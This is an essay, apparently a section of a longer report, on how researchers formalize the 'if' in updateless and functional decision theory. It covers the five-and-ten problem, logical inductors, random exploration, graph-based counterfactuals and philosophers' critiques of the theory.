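Dai asked what would follow if an algorithm returned one output instead of another. Researchers who formalized his question mostly read "if" as the material conditional, which is true whenever its premise is false. A critic can therefore accept all the theorems about the five-and-ten problem but deny that they reveal anything about UDT.

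### The wrong kind of "if"

Chris Leong, a LessWrong contributor, objected in an exchange about counterfactuals that spurious counterfactuals are an issue in the five-and-ten problem only because researchers used the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one. He thinks they did this so that they could keep using proof systems. He was impressed by how far this had got them, but not surprised that it had limits.

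The objection is strong for this problem. The English sentence "if I took the $10, I would get $0" is false. The agent instead proves a material implication, which Dai never told an agent to act on.

Leong expected almost any other formal system to avoid the mistake, so he gives a new formalism little credit for avoiding it. He also thinks formalisms are overrated and can obscure more than they reveal unless people use them very carefully. He would rather see philosophical arguments for an account of counterfactuals than a list of its nice properties.

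A proposal by another LessWrong contributor fits Leong's expectation. In it, U receives the agent program as an input. To evaluate an action, the agent makes a copy of itself with that action written in and works out what U returns for the copy, which is $10 if the copy takes the $10 and $5 if it takes the $5. Neither calculation starts from a false premise, so the spurious proof cannot be constructed.

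A commenter replied that this is basically causal decision theory and might fail on other problems that proof-based UDT was supposed to solve. One such problem is Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, because writing an action into the agent's copy doesn't change the predictor's separate program B.

The new "if" solves the five-and-ten problem, but the contributor pointed out another drawback, which is that the agent can no longer discover by deduction what else depends on its choice. In a single prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agent in effect imagines being only CooperateBot or DefectBot, and PrudentBot defects against both. The agent therefore expects PrudentBot to defect either way, so it defects too.

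### Bets on actions that nobody takes

Material implication isn't the only cause of the trouble, because agents that don't use it can fail too. The person Leong was debating gave the example of an evidential agent that is certain it will take the $5. To find the expected value of taking the $10, this agent has to divide by the probability that it takes the $10, which is 0. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same division by zero for any agent that conditions on an action it knows it won't take. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had realized, but still thought it was hard only for systems with a particular vulnerability.

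In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, from 2017, Scott Garrabrant describes an agent that gets a definite number for the $10, but the wrong one. It uses a logical inductor, which works roughly like a market. Simple programs called traders bet on mathematical statements, and richer traders have more influence on the prices, which serve as probabilities. The agent takes whichever bill has the higher estimated payoff. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth:

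1. The trader places conditional bets that hold the estimate for the $5 at 5 and the estimate for the $10 at, say, 0.
2. The agent compares the estimates and takes the $5.
3. The bets about the $5 were accurate, so the trader loses nothing on them.
4. The bets about the $10 are void, because the agent did not take it. The trader loses nothing on these either.
5. The trader is as rich as before and does the same in the next round.

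The other traders are too poor to correct the estimate, so the agent can keep taking the $5 forever. As with the spurious proof, the agent's belief about the $10 keeps it from ever testing that belief, but this argument doesn't rely on an implication with a false premise.

A commenter noted that agents with an oracle, such as modal UDT, don't need a repair here, and concluded that the fault lies in the approximation, not the theory. Someone else agreed that provability can fix this example. The agent takes the $10 if the inductor respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved. But researchers turned to logical inductors for problems where an agent can't prove what its actions lead to, and this fix isn't available for those problems.

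The same gap appears in more recent work on agents that model themselves. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else and treat each action as evidence about the world. Because the prediction for an action with probability 0 is undefined, the researchers assume a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every possible history has positive probability.

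Such an agent may eventually become certain of what it does. Meulemans and colleagues then define the missing predictions as the limit of a series of increasingly certain beliefs. Many series lead to the same certainty, and they can give different predictions. For example, two copies of an agent in a prisoner's dilemma may each be certain that both will cooperate. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0.

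| Where the vanishing probability goes | What the agent expects if it defects | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| both defect | the other defects | 2 | 1 |
| only this agent defects | the other cooperates | 2 | 3 |

The first row is the paper's own example, in which cooperating is best. In the second row, the agent is just as certain that both will cooperate, but defecting is best. For the objective version of their theory, Meulemans and colleagues let an "external designer" or a natural process supply the missing predictions. In Dai's theory, the intuition module did this.

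Before the limit, the prior plays this role. In one of their repeated games, each agent starts with some probability that the other is its exact copy. Suppose a randomly drawn strategy has a 25% chance of defecting forever against a defector. Two copies then come to cooperate if each starts with a probability above 20% that the other is its copy, and otherwise they always defect.

They also prove that, in their general setting, any set of deterministic policies can be optimal according to beliefs that experience never contradicts. For example, an agent may believe that any change in its behavior would be catastrophic, and so never discover its mistake. These agents don't search for proofs, yet they can get stuck in the same way as the agent that keeps taking the $5. So the narrow form of Leong's objection, which blames material implication alone, is wrong. A broader form survives, because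 all these agents evaluate an action by adding "I take it" to what they already believe about themselves.

### What random exploration requires

The obvious repair is to make the agent sometimes act at random. Bets about the $10 then occasionally count, and the rich trader loses money on them. Garrabrant shows that an agent that explores this way learns to take the $10 except when it is exploring.

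He sees two problems with this. An agent that makes many decisions will sooner or later explore a disastrous action. The more serious problem is that the agent can now take an action for two different reasons, and the consequences may depend on the reason. The troll in Troll Bridge exploits this, but the problem can arise without a troll.

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem many times. It takes each action at random 1% of the time, and otherwise takes the one that has paid more on average. The predictor knows the agent's habits but can't foresee when it will explore. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the opaque box hold $1,000,000 multiplied by the predicted probability of one-boxing.

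| Agent's usual choice | Predicted chance of one-boxing | One box pays | Two boxes pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| two boxes | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

In both rows, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent learns to take both. It earns about $11,000 a round when it could have earned about $990,000. Garrabrant gives the same argument for a similar game, and adds that such an agent also learns to defect against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

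Now suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent that uses the same random numbers, and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. The copy explores whenever the agent does, so the agent finds the box full when it takes one box and empty when it takes two, and it learns to take one box.

In an intermediate case, the copy shares the agent's random numbers in a fraction c of the rounds and draws its own in the rest. One-boxing then pays on average 1,000,000c − 1,000 dollars more than two-boxing, so the agent learns to take one box if c is above 0.1%. With no correlation, it always learns to take both.

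Slepnev had raised the same difficulty when he rejected random actions for his 2011 agent. To provide the correlation, a designer would have to connect the agent and everyone who predicts it to a common source of randomness. That means finding the agent's copies in advance, which proof search was supposed to make unnecessary.

A predictor powerful enough to foresee the exploration also solves this problem, but Garrabrant's second obstacle remains. In his game, the agent knows a bit b, and the predictor assigns equal probability to 0 and 1. The agent takes $5 or $10. If b is 1, it also gets a large bonus, say $100, provided the predictor expects that the agent would take the $5 if b were 0.

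Always taking the $10 is worth $10, while taking the $10 if b is 1 and the $5 if b is 0 is worth $57.50 on average. The learning agent still takes the $10 every time, because when b is 1, its action doesn't affect what it would do if b were 0, and when b is 0, there is no bonus to win.

A Bayesian agent could return to its prior over b and choose a policy. Garrabrant writes that nobody knew how to do this with a logical inductor, which has no such prior to return to. The proof-based agent refused to pay in the counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi because PA had already settled the digit. An agent that uses a logical inductor doesn't rely on PA but fails in a similar way, so a change of logic alone is unlikely to make an agent updateless about computations.

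### Intervention and proof search compared

Soares and Fallenstein describe two ways to formalize UDT. One uses proof search, and the other uses a graph of logical and causal connections, with a node for the output of the agent's algorithm. To evaluate an action, the agent sets that node to the action and works out what else changes. Setting a node does not require assuming a falsehood, so the graph version comes closer to the counterfactual "if" that Leong wants.

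The two methods can disagree about very simple programs. Suppose High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1, and the question is which action would be best for a program that always returns Low. The graph method sets the output to High, gets a payoff of 3, and recommends High. Proof search may recommend Med. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the search checks Med before High, it stops when it finds this proof.

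A consistency argument like the one for modal UDT shows that proof search avoids this error when the program it evaluates is the agent running the search. Soares and Fallenstein still find the failure troubling and doubt that logical implication is the right way to define these counterfactuals.

They also consider a prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above, against an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. In the table, p is a fixed probability that the opponent cooperates.

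| Version | Cooperating | Defecting | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| graph that links the opponent to the agent's algorithm and to chance | 1.6 | 1.4 | cooperate |
| graph that detects only perfect copies | 2p | 2p + 1 | defect |
| proof search | no provable outcome | no provable outcome | first action in the list |

A programmer could fix proof search by making the universe program return average payoffs. PA would then prove the figures in the first row, and the agent would cooperate. All of these versions fit the instruction to choose the output with the best logical consequences, so by the tests set out at the start of the report, the informal statement did not specify which one to use.

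Unlike proof search, this approach needs a graph, and the counterfactual looks easy because someone has already drawn it. Soares and Fallenstein know of no method for constructing such a graph from a description of the world. The method would have to recognize the agent's algorithm in a different programming language or in deliberately obscured code, and determine how a change in one algorithm's output affects another algorithm that models it imperfectly.

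### The philosophers' complaint

Academic philosophers have mostly criticized functional decision theory, UDT's close relative. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), published parts of a referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He objects that they do not explain how to calculate probabilities on the impossible supposition that a mathematical function has a different output, and raises three difficulties:

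- Mathematicians who suppose a falsehood accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If the theory works that way, then if it recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and would also contain a million.
- An agent that supposes the falsehood while remaining certain of the axioms of arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities, because the axioms entail that the supposition is false.
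- If the theory gave a different output in one problem, would its outputs in other problems stay the same? If not, it may recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

The proof-based agents address the first difficulty. Schwarz says in passing that the difference between truth and provability won't help, but Slepnev's 2011 agent relies on that difference to exclude false payoffs in Newcomb's problem. Troll Bridge shows that some provable consequences are still not sensible.

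MacAskill makes a broader complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He writes that without an account of its counterfactuals, the theory is more "a promissory note" than a new decision theory. When he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he gets one with radically different laws of nature and nothing of value in it.

Soares and Fallenstein had given an example that suggests the opposite. We can easily imagine how internet cryptography would fail if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They think this conditional would still seem valid after a proof that P and NP are different. People appear to reason sensibly about some impossible suppositions, but the example does not explain how.

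MacAskill also denies that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where an ordinary calculator doesn't. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means abroad. Proof-based UDT avoids this question for programs. If PA proves that one program always returns the negative of what the other returns, each program's output determines the other's, whether or not they count as running the same algorithm. But somebody still has to translate the physical calculators into programs, and MacAskill's doubt applies to that step.

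Levinstein and Soares, who defend functional decision theory, concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the theory still needs nontrivial logical counterfactuals and a notion of similarity to be fully specified. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in the post *Functional Decision Theory*, subtitled "Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong", argues that ordinary probabilities cannot take their place. If a predictor merely checks for a gene that is common among two-boxers, an agent that asks what its own output would be evidence for will take one box, although functional decision theory is supposed to ignore such correlations.

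In reply to MacAskill, Demski pointed to modal UDT, in which a deterministic agent has a well-defined set of possible worlds to consider. He thought such toy models give some support to the idea that logical counterfactuals make sense. He added that Bayesians already accept priors that no objective fact determines, and that logical counterfactuals might be subjective in the same way. But he granted that less indeterminacy is still better.

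The philosopher Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, denies that most agents need impossible suppositions. A person who doesn't know which algorithm they use can suppose that their algorithm, whichever it is, recommends one box, and this could easily be true. Schwarz had suggested a similar supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

The difficulty returns if an agent is certain which algorithm it uses and remains certain while supposing a different output. Kocurek notes that this is rare among people but may be reasonable for AI systems that can read their own code. The agents in the proof-based literature know their code through quining, so his first answer doesn't apply to them.

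Kocurek has a second answer for these cases, which also addresses Schwarz's worry about coherence. The agent reinterprets the words it uses to state the supposition, while the theorist describing the agent keeps the ordinary meanings of "not" and "and". The agent's probabilities can then obey the usual axioms as the theorist states them. He doesn't claim his theory is complete, because someone still has to decide which reinterpretations are reasonable.

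### The case for exact toy models

Fallenstein defended toy models in a comment on another researcher's post, which relied on "logical expectations" without fully defining them. Fallenstein wrote that such a notion lets one argue about what an agent will do but not prove it. If the mathematics is fully specified, one can prove theorems about the agent or even write a program that computes its choice. Full specification also makes it easier to see what a result assumes, for example that a problem is fair. If the author leaves out the assumption, someone else can show that the result is false as stated. The other researcher agreed that fully specified models are best.

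While Fallenstein and Soares were working on modal UDT, a program led them to a mistake in their whiteboard proof. They don't expect anyone to run these idealized agents. They want a formal description of good decisions because, without one, it is hard to justify much confidence in a practical method for making them.

Leong's warning still applies to how people interpret the theorems. A proof that modal UDT takes both boxes is about one agent with a particular default and order of actions, and someone who forgets this may blame UDT for a programmer's choice. But researchers could identify those choices as the cause only because the agent was specified precisely enough that they could change one detail at a time.

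Sjölander (2026) argues in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that mainstream decision theory is also vague. He complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and that they rarely separate an agent's subjective probabilities from the objective ones. He proposes structural equation models, which have one equation for each variable, as a common language. To find out what would happen if an agent acted differently, one replaces the equation for the action with a fixed value. This makes the counterfactual exact once the equations exist. But when the agent's copies and predictors are also part of the world, someone still has to decide which equations contain the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein found the same gap in the graph version of UDT.
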